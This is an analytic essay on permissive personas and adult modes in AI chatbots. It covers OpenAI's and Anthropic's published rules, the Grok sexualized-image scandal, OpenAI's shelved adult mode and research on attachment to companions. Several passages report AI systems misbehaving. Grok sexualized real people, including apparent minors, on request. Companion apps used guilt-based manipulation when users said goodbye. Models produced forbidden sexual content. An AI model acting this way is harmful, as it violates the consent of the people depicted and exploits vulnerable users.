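# Should AI products let users choose personas that relax default behavioral norms?

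## What a permissive mode changes and what it leaves alone

By default, an AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude does not swear at the person using it, write explicit sex scenes or profess love. Each of these is a default norm, a behavior that the maker chose and that the product shows unless someone with permission changes it. Some products let users change some of these norms through a setting or a persona, which is a character whose name, voice and temperament the model takes on. A permissive mode is a user-selected setting or persona that relaxes one or more default norms. An adult mode is a permissive mode that allows sexual content and that its maker intends for adults only. Hard limits are rules that hold whatever the user selects, and the standard example is the ban on sexual content involving minors.

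The effect of a permissive mode depends on who has permission to change each rule and which norms the mode relaxes. Swearing has very little to do with pretending to be human, for example, yet people often argue about such modes as if each were a single switch from safe to unsafe.

A company can set a model's behavioral norms in two main ways. It can fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Or the company can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user usually never sees. A permissive mode may use either method.

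### The layers of permission

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 edition), the company's published rules for model behavior, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the one with the higher level applies. Root rules, the highest level, come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI also sets the system rules, but it can vary them between products or according to facts about the user, such as age. The next two levels are instructions from the developer (the business that builds an application on the model) and then from the user. The lowest level is what OpenAI calls guidelines.

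Personas mostly affect guidelines, the lowest level in OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions. A user-level default changes only when someone explicitly asks, while a guideline can be overridden implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A persona has only the authority of whoever wrote it. If a user tells the model to play a demon that obeys no rules, that is still a user-level instruction, and root rules override it. OpenAI also instructs the model not to let lower-level text, including its own earlier replies, influence how it interprets higher-level principles, and to treat forbidden content in cipher or in another language as the same content.

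OpenAI's companion essay, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), explains why some defaults rank a step higher than others. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the request outranks a low-level policy against abuse. Truthfulness and objectivity rank above tone because OpenAI wants any change in them to follow an explicit instruction, so that the user can see it happen. An adult can therefore have the model argue a position it would otherwise reject, but must ask for this explicitly.

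OpenAI also commits in the 2025 edition to never letting customization or personalization in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, override anything above the guideline level. Together, the two rules seem to mean that a personality from ChatGPT's menu may change how the model talks, but only a user's request can change whether it tells the truth. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same restriction but doesn't require it, as long as they comply with its usage policies. So a business that builds a companion chatbot (one designed to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship) on the same model may change the model's behavior more than ChatGPT's menu does, through instructions its customers may not know exist.

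The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The structure that governs permissive modes is much the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged: users can still override user-level rules explicitly, and guidelines can still be overridden implicitly. OpenAI did loosen its rules on tone, retiring most of its detailed style guidance so that style adapts to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model may take a particular perspective when a user asks for it, but should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like to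 hear it.

Sexual content fits this scheme less neatly. The 2025 edition prohibits it in every circumstance only when it involves minors. Erotica and gore are allowed only in specific contexts, such as educational, medical or historical ones, but that restriction appears in a chapter that OpenAI describes as containing hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. An adult who asks for erotica outside those contexts is therefore not supposed to get it, and choosing a persona doesn't change that. The restriction is still less firm than the ban on content involving minors, because OpenAI could relax it for adults whenever it chose. An adult mode in ChatGPT would be a permission of this kind, granted by the company. OpenAI already uses age to tighten the rules. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and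 its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August revision concerning which relational interactions are appropriate for them.

Another layer of limits lies outside the model. People who break or circumvent OpenAI's safeguards may lose access to its systems under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20. Finding a way to talk the model past a limit does not give a user permission to exceed it.

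Anthropic reaches a similar layering by a different method. In January 2026 it released a long document it calls a constitution for Claude, which Frazier (2026) described as a novel approach to training frontier models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic keeps rigid rules for a set of absolute prohibitions, the "hard constraints," and otherwise explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgment. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, the operators who build on its models adjust Claude's behavior within them, and end users adjust it further within what the operator allows.

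Under the January text, an adult user can ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal troubles, as long as nothing in the conversation points to danger. Operators can give Claude a different name and personality, but they cannot have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and they cannot stop it from pointing a user to emergency services when a life is at risk. The hard constraints prohibit child sexual abuse material but don't cover erotica about adults, which depends on Anthropic's more specific policies and the setting in which an operator deploys the model.

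Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. This difference shows in how each company handles personas. OpenAI treats a persona as a question of which instructions outrank others, while Anthropic compares Claude to an actor whose own values should stay the same from part to part.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. A rule in either is decent evidence of what a company wants a mode to leave alone, but weaker evidence of what happens in a given chat. When OpenAI measured its models' compliance with the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in percentage terms, and in October 2026 the company still conceded that its models do not fully reflect the document.

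### Four kinds of loosening

The norms that a mode can relax fall roughly into tone, content, relationship and protective conduct.

Tone covers profanity, insults, sarcasm and bluntness. Both companies leave most of it to the user, which seems right, since a person who asks for a roast expects to be insulted. It is less clear what else counts as tone. In its October revision, OpenAI cut sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, and classed them as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. If that is correct, a setting that a company advertises as a change of voice could also change something more important.

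Content means what the model will depict, mainly explicit sex and gore. A graphic scene between two invented adults contains no claims about the model or the reader. The concerns are who is reading and whom the scene portrays, and they would apply to the same scene in a novel.

Relationship is the model's stance toward the user, such as acting romantic or jealous, or saying that it missed them. A companion can do all of this without one explicit word, and can keep doing it for weeks, whereas an obscene joke is over in a line. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu et al., 2026) argues that romantic platforms differ from general-purpose systems in cultivating attachment, emotional dependence and continuous self-disclosure. OpenAI treats part of this as more serious than swearing. In October 2025 it added a root-level section to the Model Spec, which users cannot switch off, against behavior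 that feeds a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

Protective conduct is what the model owes a person whatever role it is playing. It includes the model's response to a suicidal user and its honesty about being an AI. Not all of it is a hard limit. OpenAI ranks truthfulness as a default that users can explicitly override, so someone who sets up a story and asks the model to play a human character has arguably consented to hearing that character say "I'm human." A company that built the same claim into a persona for every customer would be deceiving people who had not agreed to it. The boundary between protective conduct and relationship is also blurry. A fictional girlfriend's "I love you" is part of the fiction until the user sincerely asks whether anyone is there, at which point protective conduct applies.

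A persona can change a model's tone without changing how it protects the user. Suppose a man picks a foul-mouthed drill sergeant persona to bully him through a running plan. He skips Tuesday's run, and the model calls him a lazy bastard, as instructed. On Thursday he writes that he skipped again because he can't see the point of being alive. The persona's instructions cover how to talk to him when he avoids running, not what to do when he may be in danger. A model behaving as either company intends stops bullying him, asks whether he is safe right now and tells him how to reach a crisis line. If he asks whether a real person is typing, it tells him that it is an AI. It may still swear a little if that seems to keep him talking.

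The reverse case is probably more worrying. A soft-spoken companion that never curses could plead with a lonely user not to log off, or insist that it is a real woman in another city, and a profanity filter would catch neither. Rudeness is therefore a poor guide to how much a mode has relaxed the default norms.

### The products

Style presets are the mildest form. The user picks a style from a menu, and the model uses it across conversations. In late 2025, ChatGPT's menu included Professional, Friendly, Quirky and Cynical, and users could go beyond it by writing standing requests in the custom instructions box. These presets relax tone, though the ready-made ones don't relax it much. A cynical assistant may be sarcastic about a tax return, but it still helps with it. Because OpenAI's October 2026 revision largely leaves style to people's preferences, presets now mostly save users from having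 to ask for the style they want.

Content toggles allow a category of material and need not change the model's voice. In 2024, OpenAI was exploring whether it could responsibly offer sexual content in age-appropriate contexts. It later planned an adult mode for ChatGPT, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s adult mode is coming* reported in December 2025, and then shelved it. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, added a setting called Spicy to Grok's image and video generator in August 2025. A toggle is the easiest kind of permissive mode to describe to a user because it names what it allows, but it also depends most heavily on knowing the user's age.

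Companion characters relax several kinds of norms at once. The best-known example inside a general assistant is Ani, an animated flirtatious girlfriend that xAI added to Grok in July 2025. Zhan and colleagues studied the late-2025 privacy policies and terms of service of Ani and five other popular romantic products: Replika and Nomi in Western markets, and Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye in China. Ani is a permissive mode because Grok users switch to it from the ordinary assistant. Dedicated apps like Replika have no ordinary assistant, because the relationship is the product, so users effectively make the choice when they install the app.

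These products also change what happens to what people tell them, which a list of model behaviors would not cover. Replika claims in its terms a "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable" license over what users write, and all three Western platforms reserve the right to have staff review it. Only Grok, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and Zhumengdao required a written request. Zhan and colleagues found that all three Chinese platforms commit to labeling AI-generated content. Such a label puts the AI disclosure in the interface, so it stays visible even when the character never breaks role.

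## The case for and against letting adults choose

Much of the public argument over permissive modes has focused on a mode that OpenAI announced in October 2025 and never released. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, defended it with the phrase "treat adult users like adults," and critics raised concerns about children, lonely users and profit. Most of these arguments also apply to other products, though not equally to every way of relaxing default norms.

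### Reasons to offer the choice

The argument from autonomy is that competent adults may decide what lawful fiction and speech they receive, and that a sex scene between invented adults or a foul-mouthed persona is lawful and harms nobody else. On this view, a company that refuses such a request is putting its own taste in place of the user's, and it should let the user choose. Altman made roughly this case on X on October 15, 2025, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the plan to the way society treats R-rated films. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) quotes the post at length. He kept an exception for things that harm other people, which is close to John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is the only good reason for coercing an adult.

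But a company that declines to write erotica coerces nobody, just as a bookshop can decline to stock it without violating its customers' freedom. So the premises support a weaker conclusion, that a company does adults no wrong by offering the mode and that outsiders need a better reason than distaste to stop it. A defender could answer that a few assistants now handle so much of what people write that a refusal by one of them matters more than a refusal by one bookshop. That seems right, but the argument is weaker while other products will write the same scene. The film comparison is also only partly apt, because a film is the same for every viewer, whereas a companion can bring up last week's conversation.

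Altman also complained about a single default. In his October 14 post announcing the change, he wrote that OpenAI's caution over mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*). Users differ in what they want and what they can safely handle. A default strict enough for the most fragile users is too strict for most others, so the company should let people opt out of it.

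The best reply accepts all of this but denies that users should do the sorting themselves. A person in a bad state can choose a permissive persona as easily as anyone else. Being too permissive can also do more harm than being too strict. A novelist whom ChatGPT refuses loses an evening's work, but a suicidal user whom a permissive persona encourages could die. Altman promised to treat users in crisis differently, but The Daily Beast pointed out that he did not explain how OpenAI would identify them. The worry mostly doesn't apply to tone settings such as sarcasm, where it is hard to see why everyone should get the same amount.

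Another argument for offering a choice is that users already try to get around the default. A rule that makes erotica depend on context, as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec did, rewards users who invent a good pretext. After enough coaxing, neither the user nor the company can be sure which other norms the model has stopped following. With a labeled mode, the company can specify which norms are relaxed and test the mode before release. If some adults are going to get this material anyway, a labeled mode should be a more predictable way to provide it. A company could check this by comparing how often coaxing and a labeled mode lead to forbidden output.

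However, a label only describes what the company intended. If training a model to write erotica also teaches it to write things the company forbids, the label is wrong. OpenAI reportedly ran into this problem. Some users would also still try to talk an adult mode past its limits, and they would start closer to those limits.

The remaining argument for allowing adult personas is that users who are refused will go elsewhere. Many people want sexual or romantic chatbots, and some of the other companies selling them take less care, so a careful company that refuses may increase the total harm. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms took 14.5 percent of a market that OnlyFans had dominated, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. The demand is evidently real, but the figures don't show that people whom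 ChatGPT turned away are driving the growth, as the argument requires. An adult mode inside a general assistant would also reach people who would never have installed a companion app, so total use could rise even if each conversation became safer. And large, closely watched companies are not always careful, as xAI demonstrated that winter.

### Consent and the Grok images

The strongest argument against letting users decide is that some norms protect other people. A user can waive protections that exist for the user's own sake, but the protection against being sexually depicted without consent exists for the person depicted, so no setting a user selects can lift it.

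Grok has an account on the social network X, where anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Elon Musk's companies run both Grok and X. They opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a complaint later filed by the state of Virginia and described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

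Two groups estimated how many of these were sexual. Conger and her colleagues at The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41 percent, or 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center counted 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, 101 of which probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about three million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. The center's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children.

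The estimate for children is uncertain, though even its low end is appalling. It is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before counting any mistakes by the AI tool that sorted them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't support 23,000 as a minimum.

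Neither count shows how many images had a victim. The center did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted, so its three million includes both altered photographs of real people and fictional pictures that Grok made from text. The best evidence comes from Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics that covered the last week of December and New Year's Day. Of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 95 percent were replies, nearly all under someone else's post. That figure covers all requests, not just the quarter or more that asked for an image. But the image prompts often included words like "her," "remove" and "bikini," and only 6 percent of the 20,000 images in a separate sample showed a recognizable public figure. Bouchaud concluded that most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users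 or minor influencers.

One pattern in that study clearly shows the consent problem. Teenagers, most of them girls, posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Other users then replied with requests to sexualize or degrade the same teenagers, and Grok complied, although the teenagers had agreed only to the pictures they asked for.

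Musk held that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. According to Rankin, the company, now called SpaceXSI, still blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool. Blaming users is less persuasive if they didn't have to trick Grok, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that simple, direct requests were enough. It concludes that the company could have foreseen the misuse.

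The images that researchers counted in the Grok scandal are evidence about a bad default, not about permissive modes in general. According to the timeline in the AI Forensics brief, those images came from the Grok account on X, where a user only had to write a reply and did not have to opt in to anything. Spicy Mode was a separate feature on Grok's own website. Press accounts confuse the two features. Euronews (2026), for example, reported that people had undressed women with an image generator that included the Spicy setting. A company that had never offered a permissive mode could have made the same mistake with its default.

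The objection also applies to images that aren't explicit. AI Forensics gives the example of someone using AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab from her photograph. The resulting picture might pass every nudity filter and still be a serious violation. A graphic story about two invented adults violates nobody's consent, so what matters here is whether the people depicted are real. Permissive modes can produce content about both real and invented people, even in text, since a user might ask for an erotic scene about a named colleague. A text-only mode would therefore still need a hard limit on sexual content about real people.

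Grok's website is evidence against a permissive mode, or at least against the way xAI ran one. In mid-January AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations there and found that the great majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians and images of suspected minors. Conger and colleagues reported that X's new restrictions did not extend to Grok's website or app. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described sexualized images of celebrities that the company took down only after inquiries. A company that offers a mode producing photorealistic nudity has to distinguish real people from invented ones every time, and if it is careless, it will hurt people who never used its product.

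Limits can help when companies impose them. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to under 10 percent by January 13 and 14. Federica Fedorczyk, who studies AI and criminal justice at Oxford, argues in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* (2026) that developers must build safeguards in from the start rather than add them later, and the images Grok posted before the drop support her view. The European Union has taken a narrower approach with a ban, in effect since early December 2026, on nudification tools, meaning AI that undresses people in pictures.

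### The user, the seller and the child

Consent has a different weakness when the person at risk is the user. Opting in protects people only if they choose while thinking reasonably clearly. Someone might pick a devoted companion out of loneliness, distress or compulsion, so the people who opt in may include a large share of those it could hurt. They also agree at the start to something that may look quite different after two months. OpenAI's staff reportedly flagged compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material and the displacement of real relationships.

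One argument for choice is that free societies let adults drink, gamble and date people who are bad for them, and that it is insulting to treat every lonely adult as incompetent. A company can also keep protective behavior on in every persona. These arguments work well for someone who wants a sex scene or a rude running coach. They are less convincing for companions, because the product is the attachment itself, and a crisis-line number does little about a bond that has been growing for weeks. How often such bonds do harm is a factual question that remains unsettled. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a post by the investor Mark Cuban: "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be."

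The company's financial incentives add to that uncertainty. Attached users keep coming back, which earns the company more money, so it has a reason to encourage attachment whether or not it is good for them. Its assurances about free choice therefore deserve some skepticism. Altman acknowledged the temptation in August 2025, two months before the announcement. He told an interviewer that some products would "juice growth or revenue" at the expense of the company's long-term goals, and said he was proud that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT.

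Virginia and Oregon made a much harsher accusation against Musk's companies when they sued them on November 23, 2026. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, alleged that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed Spicy Mode to win users for a lagging product. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he wrote in the complaint, which The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) also covers. No court has yet tested these allegations. But X first responded to the scandal, in early January, by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but did nothing for the women pictured in them. By AI Forensics' count, verified users accounted for 22 percent of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterward.

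Still, publishers of romance novels profit from devoted readers too, so the argument must show that companies make their money by making users worse off. It is also a weaker case against adult modes than it might seem. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 in 2025, users protested that they had lost friends and romantic partners, and nearly six thousand people signed one petition to keep GPT-4o. They had been using an ordinary assistant with no adult mode, so refusing to build one would not have prevented their attachments, though adding sex could plausibly have made them stronger.

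The last objection is that an adult mode is acceptable only if it keeps minors out, and any practical gate will let some through. On a product with a huge teenage audience, even a small failure rate means a great many children. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, and that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI told Nolan that its answer was to give the under-18 version to anyone whose age it couldn't confirm and let adults prove their age. That helps when the system can't determine a user's age, but not when it classifies a teenager as an adult with high confidence.

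This objection is serious but limited. It weakens as age gates improve, and it hardly applies to a persona that only swears. Its strength also depends on how much written erotica harms a sixteen-year-old who can easily find it elsewhere. An interactive sexual companion is probably worse for that teenager than an erotic story.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's plan faced nearly all of these arguments in practice. In a post on October 14, 2025, Altman promised a ChatGPT that could act like a friend, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing," as PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) quotes him. He also promised erotica for verified adults in December. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* noted that he did not say how explicit it could be. The day after his post, Altman wrote that the reaction had surprised him and that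 erotica was only one example of more freedom for adults.

The post also surprised Altman's staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing and AI only hours earlier. The Journal also reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue, which seems to conflict with his remark about usage-maxxing.

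The launch did not happen in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved it to the first quarter of 2026 and said the company would first improve its age prediction, Storyboard18 reported, citing an interview in The Verge.

In January OpenAI briefed the council on the plan. According to the Journal, all eight members opposed it, warning that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get access to it. One member, pointing to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. At launch the mode would have allowed explicit text but no erotic images, voice or video, and a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly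 won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026).

In early March OpenAI postponed the mode again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson attributed the delay to "work that is a higher priority for more users," according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* (2026) quotes the company telling Axios that it still believed in treating adults like adults and that "getting the experience right will take more time."

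Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. Much of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from that report, which relied on anonymous sources. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and getting them to produce it reliably was harder than the engineers expected. Models trained on data that included sexual material also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest, which the engineers struggled to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside." One senior employee left over the plan and told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family," according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026).

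OpenAI said it lacked evidence, and told the newspaper that it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had nothing to add, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). On September 6, 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that the mode had no launch date but had not been canceled, and that ChatGPT might still refuse explicit requests.

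### Which objections would survive a better product

Some complaints about the adult mode were about how well OpenAI could build it. Better data or filters might fix the trouble with forbidden scenes, but until then it weakens the case for labeled modes, because a company can't promise users a predictable mode that its own engineers find hard to predict. The age gate is also mostly a matter of execution. But if the advisers were right that minors will always get in, no improvement would fully satisfy them, and the question becomes how many children a company may let through in order to give adults the choice.

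The employee who resigned objected to replacing friends and family with software, and perfect age checks and clean training data would not have resolved that objection. It would also apply to a companion that never said anything sexual, and it barely applies to a novelist who wants help with a bedroom scene.

The "sexy suicide coach" warning could describe either of two dangers. One is that a model playing a lover will stay in character when the user talks about dying, a failure of protective conduct that a company can test for and perhaps correct. The other is the bond itself, which testing won't remove. The known cases don't show which danger is the real one, because they arose without any adult mode. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. One concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who, his family alleges, discussed suicide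 with the ordinary ChatGPT more than 200 times. A working age gate would have kept him out of an adult mode. These cases are a reason to fix the default assistant first, and they make it reasonable to ask for evidence before adding romance or sex to it.

Critics feared that OpenAI would exploit its users because attachment is profitable, whereas some of its investors doubted that this product would make enough money. A company whose whole business is companionship would weigh the finances differently, so OpenAI's retreat is little evidence of what such companies will do.

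The reported objections to the design had little to do with the consent of the people depicted, probably because a text-only mode can't alter a photograph to undress someone. Engadget reported that the Grok scandal still made investors more nervous.

Altman announced erotica and a friend-like personality in the same post, and the advisers' fears about dependence were mainly about the combination. An adult who asks for a single explicit story needs a much narrower permission than one who wants a continuing sexual companion. A mode limited to explicit fiction, with no continuing character, would have avoided much of the worry about attachment. It would still have needed a working age gate and a model that could write about sex without producing content OpenAI forbids.

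## What is known about adults who use permissive companions

OpenAI's advisers feared that erotica would make people dependent on ChatGPT, but a chatbot can be affectionate without being explicit, or the reverse. To learn which does harm, researchers would have to recruit adults who want a permissive companion, randomly vary both how affectionate it is and whether it writes sex scenes, and follow everyone for months. Several trials since 2025 have done part of this by varying the chatbot's warmth or comparing a companion with another pastime, but their volunteers hadn't been looking for a companion. Adults who had been looking for one appear mainly in surveys and forum posts, which can't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

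### Affection in randomized trials

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. They randomly assigned each person to one of five warmth settings and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics. The chatbot was formal and distant at the coldest setting, while at the warmest it joked, professed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and acted as if it cared about the user.

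People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. On average over the month, people with a warm chatbot reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people with a cold one, and by the end they were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warmth made no discernible difference to their depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connections. Random assignment means the warmth caused the differences in attachment. It is less certain that warmth would have the same effect on someone who picks a girlfriend persona because he is lonely.

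The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence forming. About 23 percent of participants fit this pattern. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, roughly one more person fit it, and when the chatbot was warm and the conversations were personal, the figure was one in 11. The pattern is based on a month of self-ratings and is not a diagnosis. Still, if a rate close to one in 11 held for a product with millions of users, it would affect many people.

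Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest chatbot put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to that peak. Kirk and colleagues point out that choosing between a friendly and a professional voice looks superficial, yet warmth moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points along a scale from tool to friend. A "friendly" preset may therefore belong partly with the relationship norms, even if it never flirts.

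A smaller trial of a real companion product found less to worry about. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they said the activity affected their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22 percent of the Replika users had kept chatting after the study, while 62 percent of the word-game players had kept playing.

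This counts against the view that companions are addictive by nature. But only 78 people completed the Replika arm, so the trial could easily have missed a modest harm, or a serious harm to a few people. Six people were still using Replika at the follow-up, and a product that bores most of the people who try it can still be hard for some of them to stop using. Guingrich and Graziano also found that participants who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. These findings are correlational, and a separate measure of social health didn't show the same link.

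Two other studies are harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely, socialized slightly less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes could reflect holidays or the season, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. The trial can answer the narrower question of whether an engaging voice or personal topics changed loneliness and dependence, because participants were randomly assigned to them. OpenAI and MIT had registered that question in advance, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues, in which those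 who used chatbots for emotional conversation grew more attached but not more dependent.

None of these trials had a group that received sexual content. Replika's erotic roleplay had been a subscription feature, and Guingrich and Graziano's participants didn't have to pay for the app, so probably few of them had access to it. The trials therefore provide evidence about the effects of affection and everyday chat, but not of erotica.

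There is also some evidence of benefit. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study that found causal evidence that companions reduce loneliness. This may be compatible with the null results if the relief is brief. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month and didn't extend to their general wellbeing.

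Some of the attachment may come from manipulative tactics that a company could ban while still allowing erotica. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or pretending to physically hold the user back. These tactics kept people chatting longer.

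### How people use intimate chatbots

Using AI for company is fairly common. A third of the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published a discussion paper on the subject, *Artificial Intimacy*, on November 24, 2026. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports from Ofcom's research that 64 percent of adults had used a chatbot in the past six months, and Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) says that both adults and children use them for companionship. These figures don't distinguish a romantic relationship with a chatbot from a conversation about a bad day, or measure the effects of either.

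The most detailed source on what people want from an intimate chatbot is *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Character.AI, where users write characters for others to chat with. The researchers analyzed the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random, along with 2,078 Reddit posts. Among the popular characters, 63 percent were described as having an intimate relationship with the user, such as boyfriend or secret crush. About a quarter involved unequal power, often with the character as the user's boss or captor, and 22 percent involved violence or abuse.

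Kieserman and colleagues argue that many of these users want a scene more than a lasting partner. The plots resemble those of popular romance novels, including kidnappings and mafia bosses. If they are right, much of the demand for intimate roleplay is closer to a demand for fiction, which supports treating it separately from a continuing companion. The distinction isn't sharp, though. Some posters described spending whole days on the site, and one who averaged almost seven hours a day said it made them lonelier. Another was grateful that the site had drawn them away from more harmful addictions.

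The study can't show that Character.AI caused any of this, or how common it is. The descriptions show what their writers hoped the characters would do, and the researchers did not see the chats. The population was also not limited to adults. The site still admitted 13-year-olds in the United States when the researchers collected the data, and a fifth of the popular characters were set in schools.

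Sexual use is even harder to count. For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) collected 5,504 posts from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions and used three language models to sort them by topic. In 970 of the posts, people wrote mainly about their relationship with their own chatbot. Sexual roleplay was the main subject of 73 of these (7.5 percent), while companionship and romance each accounted for about 46 percent.

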